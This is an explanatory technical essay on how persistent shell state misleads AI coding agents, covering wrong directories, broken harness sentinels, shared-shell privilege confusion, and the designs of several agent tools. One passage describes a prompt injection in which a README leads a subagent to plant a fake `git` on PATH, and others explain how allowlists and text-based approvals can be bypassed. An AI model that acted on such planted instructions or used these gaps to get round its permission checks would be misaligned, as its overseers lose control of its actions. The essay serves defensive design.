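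Finally, a relative path can refer to a different file after an earlier step changes the current directory. Bash and the programs it starts interpret `tests/quick`, `../config` and `*.log` relative to that directory, and some programs use it even when the command contains no path. For example, `pytest` without arguments normally collects tests from the current directory and its subdirectories, and `git add -A` acts on whichever repository contains the current directory. If a path doesn't exist in the new directory, the agent gets an error. The change is more dangerous when several directories in a project have the same layout, such as a `tests` folder in every component, because the command then succeeds on the wrong files.

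### Wrong directories in practice

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, give a detailed case. They studied agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent has to complete from the command line. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. It was working through Terminus2, the harness that types commands into a tmux terminal. At its second step the agent tried to find the repository and enter it:

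```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

The command printed nothing, and the agent took this as success. It then wrote every page of the site in `/app`, outside any repository. It saw no error until step 23, when `git add -A` reported that the directory was not a git repository.

Zhao and colleagues describe the `cd` as failing silently. That could happen if `find` finds no `.git`, because `dirname` then receives an empty string and prints `.`, the current directory. `cd .` succeeds and leaves the shell where it was. The exit status would have been zero, so a harness that reported it would not have helped. Each later relative path depended on a directory change that the agent expected but that never happened.

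*Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) measured how often agents misjudge their location during file tasks in an emulated Linux file system with tools such as `cd`, `ls` and `rm`. Mistakes about the current directory caused 23% of the failures with GPT-4.1, 29% with GPT-4.1 mini and 10% with o3, all OpenAI models from 2025. These percentages are rough, since the GPT-4.1 figure is 3 failures out of 13, and newer models may well do better. When Song and colleagues made `cd` report the new directory and its contents, among other changes to the environment, GPT-4.1's directory failures fell from three to one.

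Users of commercial agents have reported the same kind of mistake. In *'cd' command*, posted in about early May 2025, a Cursor user wrote that the agent lost track of its location after a `cd` and changed similarly named directories in the wrong place. The user had set a rule against `cd`, but the agent stopped following it almost every hour. *Stateless Tools*, an undated note, calls the working directory a pernicious form of state and says Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 is very bad at tracking it. In its example, Cursor had to enter the right part of a three-part project to run each set of tests, and it lost track of where it was. According to another undated post, *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir*, a `cd` in Claude Code lasted for the rest of the session, which the model did not account for, and a setting to change this has since been added.

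An agent can also make the opposite mistake. In *Agent forgets current location in folderstructure*, also undated, the agent was already in the `backend` directory and tried to enter it again. It needed eight attempts to run one script. This wasted time but did no damage, because the wrong paths didn't exist.

A directory can also disappear while the shell is still in it. Keith reports this in *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, for a Cursor version built on 23 June 2026. His agent worked in a git worktree, an extra working copy of a repository, and later removed it. Its next commands did not return properly, so the agent told him the shell was unresponsive and asked him to run the command himself. It recovered when he told it to use a proper working directory. Cursor acknowledged this as a previously reported bug that makes commands fail silently or hang.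 Running `pwd` isn't a reliable check here, because in bash it can keep printing the path of a deleted directory.

Several Cursor reports from 2026 look alike but have a different cause. Cursor's shell tool lets the model name a working directory with each command, and in these cases the tool did not apply it:

- In *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`*, from April 2026, Cursor's staff confirmed from their logs that the tool had received the directory and not used it.
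- In spring 2026 the user reiz_fizz, who had twenty repositories open in one window, found that files landed in the wrong repository with no indication. Cursor confirmed the bug.
- *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces* concerns a build of 20 May 2026. Git commands returned the history of one repository while the line under the output named another as the current directory.
- *Shell `working_directory` parameter doesn't affect things inside the sandbox* describes the fault again in a build of 27 August 2026.

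These four cases are not state poisoning, because no earlier command caused them. They show that specifying a directory in the request is reliable only if the harness applies it correctly. In the May report, checking the line that states the directory would still have given the agent the wrong answer.

*Bug Report*, on Google's coding agent Antigravity, describes commands that ran in the directories of unrelated projects, but the report's date and the cause of the errors are unclear. Reports like these show that such errors happen but not how often, because people write them only when they notice a problem.

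All of these reports concern directories or names, not stale variables. That is weak evidence that stale variables are rare, because an agent in the wrong directory tends to run into a missing file or a message from git eventually, while a stale variable that holds a valid address for the wrong database may never produce an error. If it does no visible harm, nobody has a reason to report it.

### When the harness misreads the result

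In the example, the harness returned the output and status of call 30 correctly, but earlier state can also make it return something false. `BashSession` reads lines until one contains the sentinel. For this to work, bash must read the `echo` line as a command, run the usual `echo`, send its output to the pipe, and still be running when the line arrives. A command from the model can break any of these conditions.

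Suppose that the agent sources a setup script which defines its own `echo` to keep messages in a log:

```
echo() { printf '%s\n' "$*" >> setup.log; }
```

The harness's `echo` line runs right after the command that sources the script, so even that call's sentinel goes into `setup.log`. The script finishes, but the harness keeps reading until its time limit, then kills the shell and returns an error. Anthropic's timeout code returns only the error message, so the model also loses any output the harness had already received. If the same call also ran a migration to change a database's structure, the migration is complete, but an agent that believes the error may run it again. Restarting the shell removes the function, but if the agent sources the script again, the new shell fails in the same way.

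Other redefinitions of `echo` do less damage, depending on how the harness looks for the sentinel. A function that puts the time in front of each message is harmless with `BashSession`, which accepts the sentinel anywhere in a line. A harness that compared the whole line would wait until it timed out. If the function prints every message twice, a second copy of the sentinel stays in the pipe. The next call has a new random sentinel, so the harness treats the leftover copy as output. With a fixed sentinel, the harness would stop at the leftover copy, and later results would be empty or belong to earlier commands. An `echo` alias normally matters only in a terminal.

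An unclosed quotation mark can keep later commands from running. After `git commit -m "Fix refund total`, bash looks for the closing quotation mark and reads the harness's `echo` line as part of the commit message, so nothing runs or prints. Sending another command to the same shell, such as `echo "ready"`, would not fix this. The first quotation mark in the new command closes the old string and the second opens another, so bash still has no complete command to run.

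A terminal at least shows that the shell is waiting. According to GNU, interactive bash prints a separate prompt, `PS2`, before each further line of an unfinished command. A model may read that prompt correctly and still fail to exit the unfinished command. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports a run in which the paper's own model, which was trained for terminal work, got stuck in a heredoc, where the shell keeps reading lines as input for a command until it reaches a chosen word. The model recognised this but kept sending the same end-of-file and Ctrl+C keystrokes until time ran out.

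Unfinished commands do not always cause a timeout. If a command ends in a backslash, bash joins it to the next line, so `ls \` becomes `ls echo DONE_7f3a91` in Anthropic's version. `ls` then reports that it can't find files called `echo` and `DONE_7f3a91`. The second name is the sentinel, so the harness treats the error message as the end of the output. The model receives a puzzling error about a missing file called `echo`, and the session continues. If the command ends in `&&`, as in `make &&`, bash prints the sentinel only if `make` succeeds, so a failed build looks like one that never finished.

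Redirection can cause an obvious failure or one that is easy to miss. After `exec > build.log`, the sentinel goes to the file and the harness reaches its time limit, as it does with the logging `echo`. After `exec 2> errors.log`, only error messages go to the file, so the sentinel still arrives and the session seems to work normally. But if the agent then misspells a directory in a `cd` command, it gets an empty result, just as it would after a successful `cd`. The exit status would show that the command failed, but `BashSession` doesn't return it.

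If an earlier call left `set -e` on, a `grep` that finds no match ends the shell before the `echo` line runs. The pipe closes, and the reading loop in `BashSession` ends without reading a sentinel. The method then returns an empty string. A `grep` without matches in a working shell gives the same result, so the model can't tell from the output that the shell has exited. The failure appears at the next call, when the harness writes to a process that no longer exists and Python raises an error that the sample code doesn't catch. If a background server still holds the output pipe open, the loop doesn't end, and the harness waits until its time limit.

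A timeout error can therefore mean that a command is still running, that it finished long ago or that it never started. The restart that follows removes the function, redirection or open string that caused the timeout. Silent failures, such as lost error messages, don't trigger a restart, so the fault stays in the shell.

If a command times out and the harness keeps using the same shell, the harness can misread the next command's result, because the old command's late output and sentinel arrive while it is reading that result. The library documented in docs.rs' *execkit 0.3.0* marks a session as "poisoned" after a timeout and refuses to run anything else in it, because the next command would put the harness and the shell out of sync. "Poisoned" has a narrower meaning here than in "state poisoning" because it doesn't refer to variables or functions.

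### Why the model may not notice

An error can cause a failure many calls later. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses. In each run, they marked the error that decided the outcome and the first visible sign of that error. The median run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first sign appeared around step 16. By then the agent had usually built further work on the mistake.

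The researchers classified 30.7% of the decisive errors as false premises, where the agent acted on an assumption about the task or its surroundings that it had not checked. The website in the wrong directory began with such an assumption. The category is broad and also includes an agent that read `sudo: not found` as a lack of permission. The researchers don't count errors about shell state separately, so their figures show how long a wrong assumption stays hidden but not how often it concerns the shell. The models, which include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are mostly from 2025, and current ones may notice wrong assumptions sooner.

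The cause can also drop out of the model's context. *Terminal-World* lists this as one of the ways its model failed. In tasks that took a lot of trial and error, terminal output filled the context, and the harness replaced the history with a summary. In the pytest example, a summary at call 20 might correctly record that the refund bug is fixed and the billing tests pass, but leave out the function.

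A command that changes the shell's state often gives no visible sign of it. Calls 1 to 3 printed nothing and returned zero, as `cd`, `export` and function definitions normally do when they succeed. A model has to run another command to check the state, and it may not do so without a reason to doubt it. Checking also doesn't always help. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a run in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had to create some directories and called a tool that reports the current directory. The tool returned the directory of the server that ran the agent's tools, not the one in the instructions. The model relied on that result instead of the absolute path it had received at the start, and used up its 20 rounds in the wrong place.

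Call 30 did contain a clue, since it reported `12 passed` and the suite has 240 tests. But that output doesn't look like an error, so the model would have had to remember the size of the suite and compare the two numbers. Agents overlook even plainer signs. Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one error signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones, although signals were about equally common in both groups.

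A second model monitoring the run catches only some of these cases. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of each of 600 runs and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no return. It recognised 18.2% of the runs that had when given only the task name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For false premises, the share rose from 15% to 32%. The requirements gave the monitor something to compare the agent's actions with. In the pytest example, the useful requirement would be that 240 tests must pass.

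### Why a rule about the text can't see the difference

Many harnesses check a command before running it, either by comparing its text with a list of allowed commands or by showing the text to a person for approval. The verdict, *A*(*c*), depends only on the command *c*, but the result, run(*c*, *s*, *w*), also depends on the shell state *s* and the world outside the shell, *w*.

In a new shell, `pytest` runs 240 tests on a local database. After call 3, it runs 12 tests on a database that other people use. A rule that allows `pytest` allows both runs, and a rule that forbids it stops the agent from testing anything. Neither a better parser nor a person who sees only the command's text could tell the two cases apart, because the text is identical. A standing permission makes the problem worse, because if the user chose "always allow" for `pytest` when the shell was new, that decision still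 applies at call 30.

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample rule of this kind, which allows a command only if its first word is one of nine, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and `echo`, and no later word is a shell operator such as `&&` or `>`. Anthropic calls the check "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary", and says that the real control is to isolate the whole session in a container or virtual machine. The reason it gives is that the check misses an operator that isn't separated by spaces, as in `cat data.txt|grep x`. Shell state is another reason, and better parsing would not remove it. The check compares the word `ls` with a list but doesn't test whether `ls` is a function in the session that will run it.

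The rule also judges the earlier commands, so it could refuse any that contaminate the shell. Anthropic's nine commands come close to this, since none of them normally changes the directory or sets a variable. But the list also excludes `cd`, `export` and `pytest`, and most programming tasks need at least some of these. Once a developer adds them, whether a particular `cd` or `export` will make a later command go wrong depends on commands the model hasn't written yet. In the example, all three preparatory steps were reasonable when the agent took them. The text of `source setup.sh` doesn't even show which variables and functions the script will set.

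Such a rule must also cover every command that can change the state, including those that seem too harmless to check. According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the official record of the vulnerability CVE-2026-22708, certain shell builtins could run in Cursor without approval and change the environment of trusted commands until version 2.3 fixed the flaw.

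A log of commands has a similar gap. Anthropic recommends recording each command before it runs and its output afterwards. For call 30, the log would contain `pytest` and `12 passed`, which looks like an ordinary successful test. To find out what ran, an investigator would have to work out the shell's state call by call from the start of the session. That is possible in the example because the log contains the text of calls 1 to 3. It is harder if the function came from a sourced script, because the log records only the script's name, and the agent may have edited or deleted the file since.

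## What happens when several agents share a shell?

When two agents use the same shell, each can change what the other's next command does, and neither sees the other's commands. To trace a fault, an investigator would have to merge both agents' logs in the order the shell received the commands. A parent agent can't do this if it has only its subagent's summary, which is unlikely to mention an exported variable.

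Leftover state makes results unreliable even when only one agent uses the shell. When several agents share it, leftover state can also let an agent bypass its restrictions, because harnesses often give a subagent fewer permissions than the agent that started it.

### One agent's state, another agent's permissions

Suppose a parent agent, B, looks after an online shop that runs on Kubernetes, a system for running programs on a group of machines called a cluster. The company has a test cluster and a production cluster, which serves customers. B is allowed to install and delete programs. B starts a subagent, A, to find out why customers are seeing errors. The harness lets A set variables and read from the clusters, but blocks any command from A that deletes something.

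The Kubernetes command-line program, `kubectl`, normally reads its settings from a file in the user's home directory, which here points to the test cluster. To read the production logs, A selects a different file:

```
export KUBECONFIG=/work/production.yaml
kubectl logs deployment/shop
```

Agent A finds the cause, reports it and finishes. To reinstall the shop on the test cluster, agent B then runs `kubectl delete deployment shop`. In a shared shell, `kubectl` inherits A's `KUBECONFIG` and deletes the shop that customers are using.

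A had no permission to delete anything, and B never chose the production cluster. The harness checked every command against the rules for the agent that sent it and found no violations. But bash runs as one process under one user account and keeps no record of which agent set a variable.

Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user couldn't write to that file, but the compiler could. It used its own permission on a target that somebody else had picked, as B does when it runs `kubectl delete`.

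Kenneth Biba had already proposed a rule against this kind of influence in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He assigned each user and each piece of data an integrity level, which expresses how far others can rely on it, and barred users from reading data from a lower level or writing data to a higher one. Agents with different levels can't share a shell without breaking this rule. If the shell state has A's lower level, B breaks the rule with every command, because bash reads the state to run it. If the state has B's higher level, A breaks the rule with every `export`.

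Subagents often warrant less trust because much of what they read comes from outside, which exposes them to prompt injection. For example, an instruction in a README could lead subagent A to put a directory from an outside contribution at the front of the shared shell's `PATH`. If that directory contains a program called `git`, agent B's next `git push` in that shell runs it.

How much an attacker gains from this depends on how much the two agents' permissions differ. If A may run any command under the same user account, it can delete the production shop without B's help, so sharing a shell adds little. But permissions also change over time. The user might approve a single upload an hour after A has finished, and a program that A left in the search path could then use that approval.

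A subagent that shares its parent's shell inherits the shell's state. If the parent exports an access token, every program the subagent then starts from that shell inherits the token, even if the harness would never have given it to the subagent.

### The noninterference test

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer precisely defined separation in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second sees. For two agents, A and B, a tester can check this by deleting A's commands from the history, rerunning B's, and seeing whether B gets the same results.

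Write *h* for a history of commands from both agents, *h*∖A for the same history without A's commands, and out(*h*) for the list of outputs that B receives. Both histories start from the same shell state and the same files. A doesn't interfere with B if

out(*h*) = out(*h*∖A) for every history *h*.

B's commands are the same on both sides of the equation, so the test does not measure how A's summary might change which commands B chooses.

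In the Kubernetes example, suppose the test cluster runs only the shop, while the production cluster also runs a program called `payments`. After the deletion, B lists what is left.

| History | Output of `kubectl delete deployment shop` | Output of `kubectl get deployments` |
|---|---|---|
| B's commands only | `shop` deleted | No deployments |
| Both agents, one shell | `shop` deleted | `payments` |
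| Both agents, separate shells | `shop` deleted | No deployments |

The shared shell fails the test because B's second output changes. The first output is the same in every row, so B gets no warning when the damage happens, as with `12 passed` in the pytest example.

With separate shells, B's commands start from a shell state *t* that A can't reach:

(*r*, *t*′, *w*′) = run(*c*, *t*, *w*)

If A also leaves the files and everything else in *w* unchanged, B passes the test. B's first command starts from the same *t* and *w* whether or not A was there, so it returns the same output and leaves the same *t*′ and *w*′ for the second command. The same reasoning applies to each later command in the history.

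A separate shell doesn't help if A changes *w*. Suppose A runs `kubectl config use-context production` instead of exporting a variable. This saves the choice of cluster in the settings file in the home directory, which B's `kubectl` reads in any shell, so B again deletes the production shop. Similarly, Claude Code prevents a subagent's `cd` from changing the main conversation's working directory, but this doesn't protect the files in that directory.

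Few users would want two agents on the same project to be completely isolated from each other. If agent A is fixing a bug, its changes to the source code are supposed to affect agent B's next test run. Giving each agent its own shell lets them share those files without sharing a working directory, variables or functions.

### Parallel tool calls

Agents that share a shell have to take turns because a shell runs one foreground command at a time. Several tool calls from a single response also have to take turns, and Anthropic tells developers to run them in order.

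If the harness handles two `BashSession` calls at the same time in two threads, the threads can read each other's output. Bash still executes the commands one after the other, in the order they reach the input pipe. But both threads read from the same output pipe, and each line goes to whichever thread reads it first. If the second thread reads the first command's sentinel, it treats the line as ordinary output because it is checking for a different sentinel. The first thread then waits for its sentinel until the harness reports a timeout, even though the command finished.

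A lock fixes this by making each thread wait until the previous command's output is complete, but agents can still move each other to the wrong directory. Suppose agent A wants to test the project in `/work/api` and agent B wants to test the one in `/work/web`. Each agent makes two calls. The first runs `cd` with the full path, and the second runs `npm test`, which tests the project in the current directory. If each agent's `cd` comes before its `npm test`, the four calls can reach the shell in six orders.

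| Order of the calls | Project A tests | Project B tests |
|---|---|---|
| A `cd`, A test, B `cd`, B test | `api` | `web` |
| A `cd`, B `cd`, A test, B test | `web` | `web` |
| A `cd`, B `cd`, B test, A test | `web` | `web` |
| B `cd`, A `cd`, A test, B test | `api` | `api` |
| B `cd`, A `cd`, B test, A test | `api` | `api` |
| B `cd`, B test, A `cd`, A test | `api` | `web` |

Only the first and last orders let both agents test their own projects. In the other four, one agent tests the other's project and may report that its own passes. With three agents, only 6 of the 90 possible orders are right. These counts are not probabilities, because some orders are more likely than others. But an agent that waits for the result of its `cd` needs another model response before it sends the test. That can take several seconds, which is plenty of time for another agent to send its own `cd`.

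Running calls in order works within one response because the model wrote them as a sequence. Two agents working separately have no common sequence for the harness to follow. They can avoid this race by joining the steps, as in `cd /work/api && npm test`, so that the lock covers both. The shell then stays in `/work/api` for the next agent, unless the first agent puts the whole command in parentheses.

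A failure in a shared shell also affects every agent using it. If agent A's command hangs and the harness restarts the shell, agent B loses its shell state too. The error message goes only to A, so B isn't told that its next command will run in a new shell.

### Crush's single shell

Crush, a coding agent from the software company Charm, used one shell for the whole application until about the start of November 2025. In an early version of *shell.go*, this shell was an object that held a list of environment variables, a working directory and a lock. Crush ran commands through a bash-compatible interpreter instead of a separate bash process. The object had no place for functions or traps, so less state carried over than in a real bash session. An even older version did use a single shell process and queued commands for it.

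Crush's `GetPersistentShell` function created a shell on the first call and returned the same shell on every later call. It took a directory as an argument but used it only on the first call. Crush's bash tool could identify which conversation a command came from, but it used that information to request permission, not to fetch the shell. All conversations in one running copy of Crush therefore shared a working directory and a set of variables.

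Crush's main agents in different conversations shared that shell, but their subagents did not, at least in the earlier release whose settings are in Charm's *config.go*. That file defines a main agent, `coder`, which has the bash tool, and a subagent, `task`, which `coder` can start to search the code. `task` has only five tools, for finding, listing, searching and viewing files, and none of them runs shell commands.

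Sharing a shell could cause trouble even if the user finishes one conversation before starting the next. Suppose the user asks for a Windows version of a Go program, and the agent runs `export GOOS=windows` to tell the Go compiler which operating system to build for. The user then opens a new conversation and asks for an ordinary build on a Mac. `go build` produces another Windows program because `GOOS` is still set, and nothing in the new conversation shows the model that an earlier command set it.

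Crush had a function, `Reset`, that replaced the shell with a new one, but according to a comment in the code, only tests used it. The setup for Charm's agent tests called it each time, so the tests started with a clean shell, but a user's new conversation did not.

An earlier commit to Crush, Hoxha's *chore: improve shell output and summary to include cwd*, added the shell's current directory to the tool's results and to the summary that replaces a long conversation. This reduces the context lost through summarizing, but in a shared shell the directory in the summary can be out of date as soon as another conversation runs `cd`. The summary also didn't list the shell's variables.

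The shared directory also affected permission requests. When a command needed approval, Crush read the shell's current directory, showed it in the request and waited for the user's answer. It then ran the command in the shared shell without checking the directory again. If a second conversation ran `cd` in the meantime, Crush ran the approved command in a different directory from the one shown to the user.

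In *chore: auto background and remove persistent shell*, kujtimiihoxha deleted the shared object and gave every command its own shell. The tool description given to the model had stated that shell state persists, but now reads "Each command runs in independent shell (no state persistence between calls)". The model can now specify a working directory with each command. Crush uses that directory both in the permission request and when it starts the shell, so a `cd` run elsewhere can't change the directory between the two steps.

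The commit includes no reason for the change, so it isn't evidence that users had run into contaminated state. The commit also moves any command that takes longer than a minute into the background, which is easier if each command already has its own shell. The new code keeps one source of confusion, because results with output still end with the directory where the command's shell finished. After `cd build && ls`, the reported directory is `build`, even though the next command starts in the project directory again.

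### Cloudflare's sessions

Cloudflare's Sandbox SDK is a library for running code in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes. Cloudflare calls each container a sandbox. In the 0.x versions, a sandbox can have several named sessions, each with its own shell. Cloudflare's *Session management* compares the sessions to terminal tabs on the same computer.

Each session in a sandbox has its own working directory and environment variables, but all sessions share files and running processes. One session can therefore read a file another has written or see a server another has started. For this reason, Cloudflare warns that sessions are "not a security boundary between users" and recommends separate sandboxes for different users and for untrusted code.

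In Cloudflare's own example of a use for sessions, an AI tool writes a web server in a session that has an API key, a secret that gives access to a paid service. The server then runs in a second session without the key. This prevents the server from inheriting the key by accident, but doesn't protect the key from a server that looks for it. If the tool saved the key in a file, the server may be able to read that file. If the tool is still running under the same user account, Linux normally lets the server read the environment the tool started with. In its newer instructions, Cloudflare tells developers to keep live API keys out of the sandbox's environment variables.

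In 0.x, commands that don't name a session run in a default session. If a developer gives two agents the same sandbox and neither names a session, they share a shell without anyone having chosen that. Trying to delete the default session fails with an error that suggests destroying the whole sandbox instead.

Cloudflare announced on 9 June 2026 that it would remove default sessions, the persistent shells it had offered by default. *Sandbox SDK 1.0*, the page that includes the announcement, says these sessions helped developers who wrote commands by hand but "confused agents and caused hard-to-trace bugs". Cloudflare gives no examples or numbers, and doesn't say whether the bugs came from several agents sharing a shell or from single agents losing track of their own state.

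Developers who stay on 0.x can turn off the default session by setting `enableDefaultSession: false`, which requires version 0.10.3 or later. Cloudflare's *2026 deprecation migration guide* advises them to do this, create a named session for commands that need shared state, and pass the directory and variables with each one-off command.

Named sessions still depend on each agent using the right name. If a command names a session that doesn't exist, the container creates it without an error. An agent that misspells a name, or uses one that another agent has deleted, gets a working shell in `/workspace` without the variables it expects. Two agents that both choose the name `build` would share a shell.

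The recommended setting had not become the default in 0.x by 24 August 2026, when Cloudflare last updated its description of sessions. *Migrate*, Cloudflare's guide to the preview of version 1.0, lists both the default session and `createSession`, the function for making named sessions, as removed. In the preview, each command runs independently, and developers who want a lasting shell have to open a terminal explicitly. Version 1.0 has since come out, and its example code also starts a new process for each command. Cloudflare will fix bugs in 0.x until 31 December 2026, and applications that stay on it keep the shared session unless their developers turn it off.

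To separate users, the same guide recommends one sandbox per user or "per trust boundary", meaning one for each group of users or programs that trust one another. According to Cloudflare's *Start a sandbox and run untrusted or generated code*, each container in the current service runs in a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel and network. If A and B have separate sandboxes, A can't change B's settings file. A developer can still let files pass between the sandboxes by copying them across, connecting both sandboxes to the same storage or starting one from a saved copy of the other's files.

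### Three arrangements compared

The two rows about `kubectl` refer to the example above, in which B means to delete the shop on the test cluster.

| | One shared shell | One shell per agent, same container | One container per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory, variables and functions | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Files | Shared | Shared | Separate, except for files that someone copies or storage that both use |
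| Running processes | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Outside services, such as databases | Shared if both agents have access | Shared if both agents have access | Shared if both agents have access |
| Commands at the same time | No, the agents take turns | Yes, but they may change the same files | Yes |
| Effect of restarting one shell | Every agent loses its shell state | One agent loses its shell state | One agent loses its shell state |
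| A has run `export KUBECONFIG=...` | B deletes the production shop | B deletes the test shop | B deletes the test shop |
| A has run `kubectl config use-context production` | B deletes the production shop | B deletes the production shop | B deletes the test shop |

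## Should an agent keep its shell or start a new one each time?

Giving each agent its own shell stops agents from changing one another's variables and working directory, but state left by an agent's earlier commands can still affect its later ones. Starting a new shell for every command removes that risk but also discards the state the agent wanted to keep.

Between tool calls, a harness can keep shell state, such as the working directory and variables, and running programs, such as a web server or a debugger. A persistent terminal keeps both, but a harness can also keep only one.

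### The case for a persistent shell

An agent with a persistent shell only has to set up its environment once. After it enters the project directory, activates a virtual environment and exports a database address, its later commands can be as short as `pytest`. Anthropic advises developers to keep the session alive for this reason.

An agent doesn't need a persistent shell to keep files and installed packages, because they are on disk. In one Anthropic example, Claude installs a Python package, writes a script and runs it. Anthropic credits the session with keeping the script available for the last step, but the example would also work with three new shells that start in the same directory.

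*Orchestral AI* (2026), which describes an agent framework with optional persistence, makes a different argument for keeping the shell. Language models learned about the command line from records of people using it, and in a person's terminal, a `cd` still applies to later commands. If the agent's shell works the same way, the model doesn't have to adapt to the harness. The argument is plausible, but models have also learned habits that suit per-call shells. The developers of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent that starts a new shell for every command, report that Claude and some other models begin their commands with `cd` and the project path without being asked.

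Persistence matters more for programs that hold something in memory. The OpenHands terminal tool lets an agent return to a Python prompt or a database client in later calls. An agent correcting customer records in a database client, for example, can open a transaction (a group of changes the database can still undo), make the correction, look at the result, and decide whether to keep it. If the client exits after each command, the database cancels the unfinished transaction. The agent could put all the steps in one script, but it would have to write the decision into the script before seeing the result.

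*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents this terminal as an advantage over competing toolkits. In its comparison from October 2025, none of the toolkits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an interactive terminal based on tmux. The OpenHands toolkit doesn't use a persistent shell for everything, though. Its `execute_command` function, which lets an application run its own commands, starts a new process each time on a local machine.

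A live shell isn't enough to run such programs. Anthropic's pipe-fed session, for example, can't handle commands that wait for input.

### What Codex keeps between calls

OpenAI's Codex keeps programs running without keeping one shell for all commands. Its `unified_exec` tool runs each command in a pseudo-terminal, a software stand-in for a terminal. *Unified execution (#3288)*, which introduced the tool, gives it an optional `session_id`. If the model includes the ID, Codex sends the text to a program that is already running. Otherwise, Codex starts a new command.

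A later change, *chore: align unified_exec (#5442)*, split the tool in two. `exec_command` starts a command, and `write_stdin` sends text to a running one. An agent working on a website might use them like this:

1. It starts the development server with `npm run dev`. After a short wait, Codex returns the output so far and a session number, and the server keeps running.
2. It runs `curl localhost:3000` to fetch a page. This is a new command in a new process.
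3. It sends Ctrl+C to the server's session, which stops the server.

If the agent runs `export PORT=4000` as a separate command between the first two steps, the variable disappears when that command's process ends. Codex keeps only the running program and its state. If that program is `bash`, the agent has a persistent shell, and anything it types there can leave state behind. State poisoning can therefore occur in Codex only in sessions where the agent has chosen to keep a shell open.

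The tool began as an experiment that users had to turn on. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Config basics* lists it as stable and on by default except on Windows. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* defines "stable" as fully supported and safe for production use. Codex still had background terminals in September 2026, when OpenAI's *config sample* included a setting for how long Codex may wait for new output from one (five minutes by default).

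A developer has copied the design in *pi-unified-exec*, an extension for another coding agent called Pi. Pi's built-in bash tool waits for each process to exit, but a development server doesn't exit on its own. The agent either sets a very long time limit and waits, or loses the server when the limit is reached.

### The case for a new shell each time

mini-SWE-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team that built SWE-agent, an earlier coding agent that kept a shell session running. The team has therefore maintained both designs. mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* gives three reasons for abandoning the running session.

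First, a harness can't easily tell when a command in a persistent shell has finished. The team tried watching process numbers and waiting for the shell's prompt to return, and found every such method "flaky". A prompt is a poor signal because ordinary commands, such as activating a virtual environment, can change it. A sentinel works better, but an unclosed quotation mark or a redefined `echo` can still stop it from arriving. With a per-call shell, the harness waits for the process to exit, but a background server can keep the harness waiting by holding the output pipe open, so the agent has to send the server's output to a file.

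A bad command can also kill a persistent session. The harness can start another shell, but the conversation still describes the old one, including its active environment and exported variables. In a per-call shell, a stray `exit` ends only the command that contains it.

The last reason is that interrupting a command can leave the shell in an unexpected state and mix up later output. Suppose an agent in a terminal sends `cd build; make; cd ..` and the harness presses Ctrl+C because `make` is taking too long. Bash stops `make` and drops the rest of the line, so `cd ..` never runs and the session stays in `build`. In a per-call shell, the next command would have started in the usual directory.

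All three reasons concern reliability, not security. A new shell runs under the same user account as the old one and can reach the same files and network, so a harmful command does the same immediate damage in either. According to mini-SWE-agent's *Nano SWE Agent*, the agent's design makes isolation easier to add because a developer only has to replace `subprocess.run`, the Python function that starts each command, with `docker exec`, which runs the command inside a container. But the container provides the protection, and a persistent shell can run in one too.

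According to the same page, independent commands make it easy to run many agents at once. A harness with persistent shells must keep a process and a connection open for every agent, and it may lose them all if it crashes. With per-call shells, the harness can resume after a crash from the saved conversation and the files on disk, losing only any command that was running.

Crush and Cloudflare have moved towards independent commands as well, and Claude Code also starts new shells but carries some state over between them.

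### What a prefix can replace

The mini-SWE-agent team acknowledges in its FAQ that the agent can't change directory or export a variable for later commands. The team says "you don't need this!" because the agent can set the directory and variables at the start of every command. It also says that none of the agent's limitations is a problem in practice.

For most shell state, the first part of this holds. Text created the state, so the same text can create it again, whether it is a directory, a variable, an option or a function. Write *p* for the prefix. Instead of run(*c*, *s*, *w*), where *s* depends on everything the agent did earlier, the harness computes

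run(*p* && *c*, *s*₀, *w*)

where *s*₀ is the initial state. A reviewer can then read the directory and variables in the command. In the pytest example, call 30 would have read `cd billing && export DATABASE_URL=postgres://staging/shop && pytest -q tests/quick`, and both the staging database and the short test folder would have been visible to the model and to anyone approving the command.

An agent can also forget the prefix. The typical mistake in a persistent shell is to run a command with old state, while in a per-call shell it is to run one with missing state. Missing state often causes an error, such as a file not being found, but a program that connects to a default database when `DATABASE_URL` is empty will do so silently. The danger depends on *s*₀. A forgotten prefix does little harm if the harness starts every shell with the address of a disposable test database, but it can damage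 live data if the harness supplies the production address.

A prefix cannot recreate a running program. It can start a new database client, but it can't restore the old client's open transaction or a debugger stopped at the line of interest. Agents can work around some of this by running a server in the background and logging its output to a file, or by starting a tmux session with one command and typing into it with later ones. But a tmux session is itself a persistent terminal, so the agent again has to work out when each command has ended. The FAQ recommends the older SWE-agent to people who want more flexibility, which seems to conflict with the claim that the limitations never matter.

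### The cost over forty commands

Suppose an agent runs forty commands in the billing part of the shop, each of which needs the same set-up:

```
cd /work/shop/billing && source /work/.venv/bin/activate && export DATABASE_URL=postgres://localhost/test && 
```

This prefix has 109 characters. Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Codex's code estimates one token for every four bytes, which makes the prefix about 27 tokens long. The agent writes it once in a persistent shell, but forty times with per-call shells, for a total of about 1,100 tokens.

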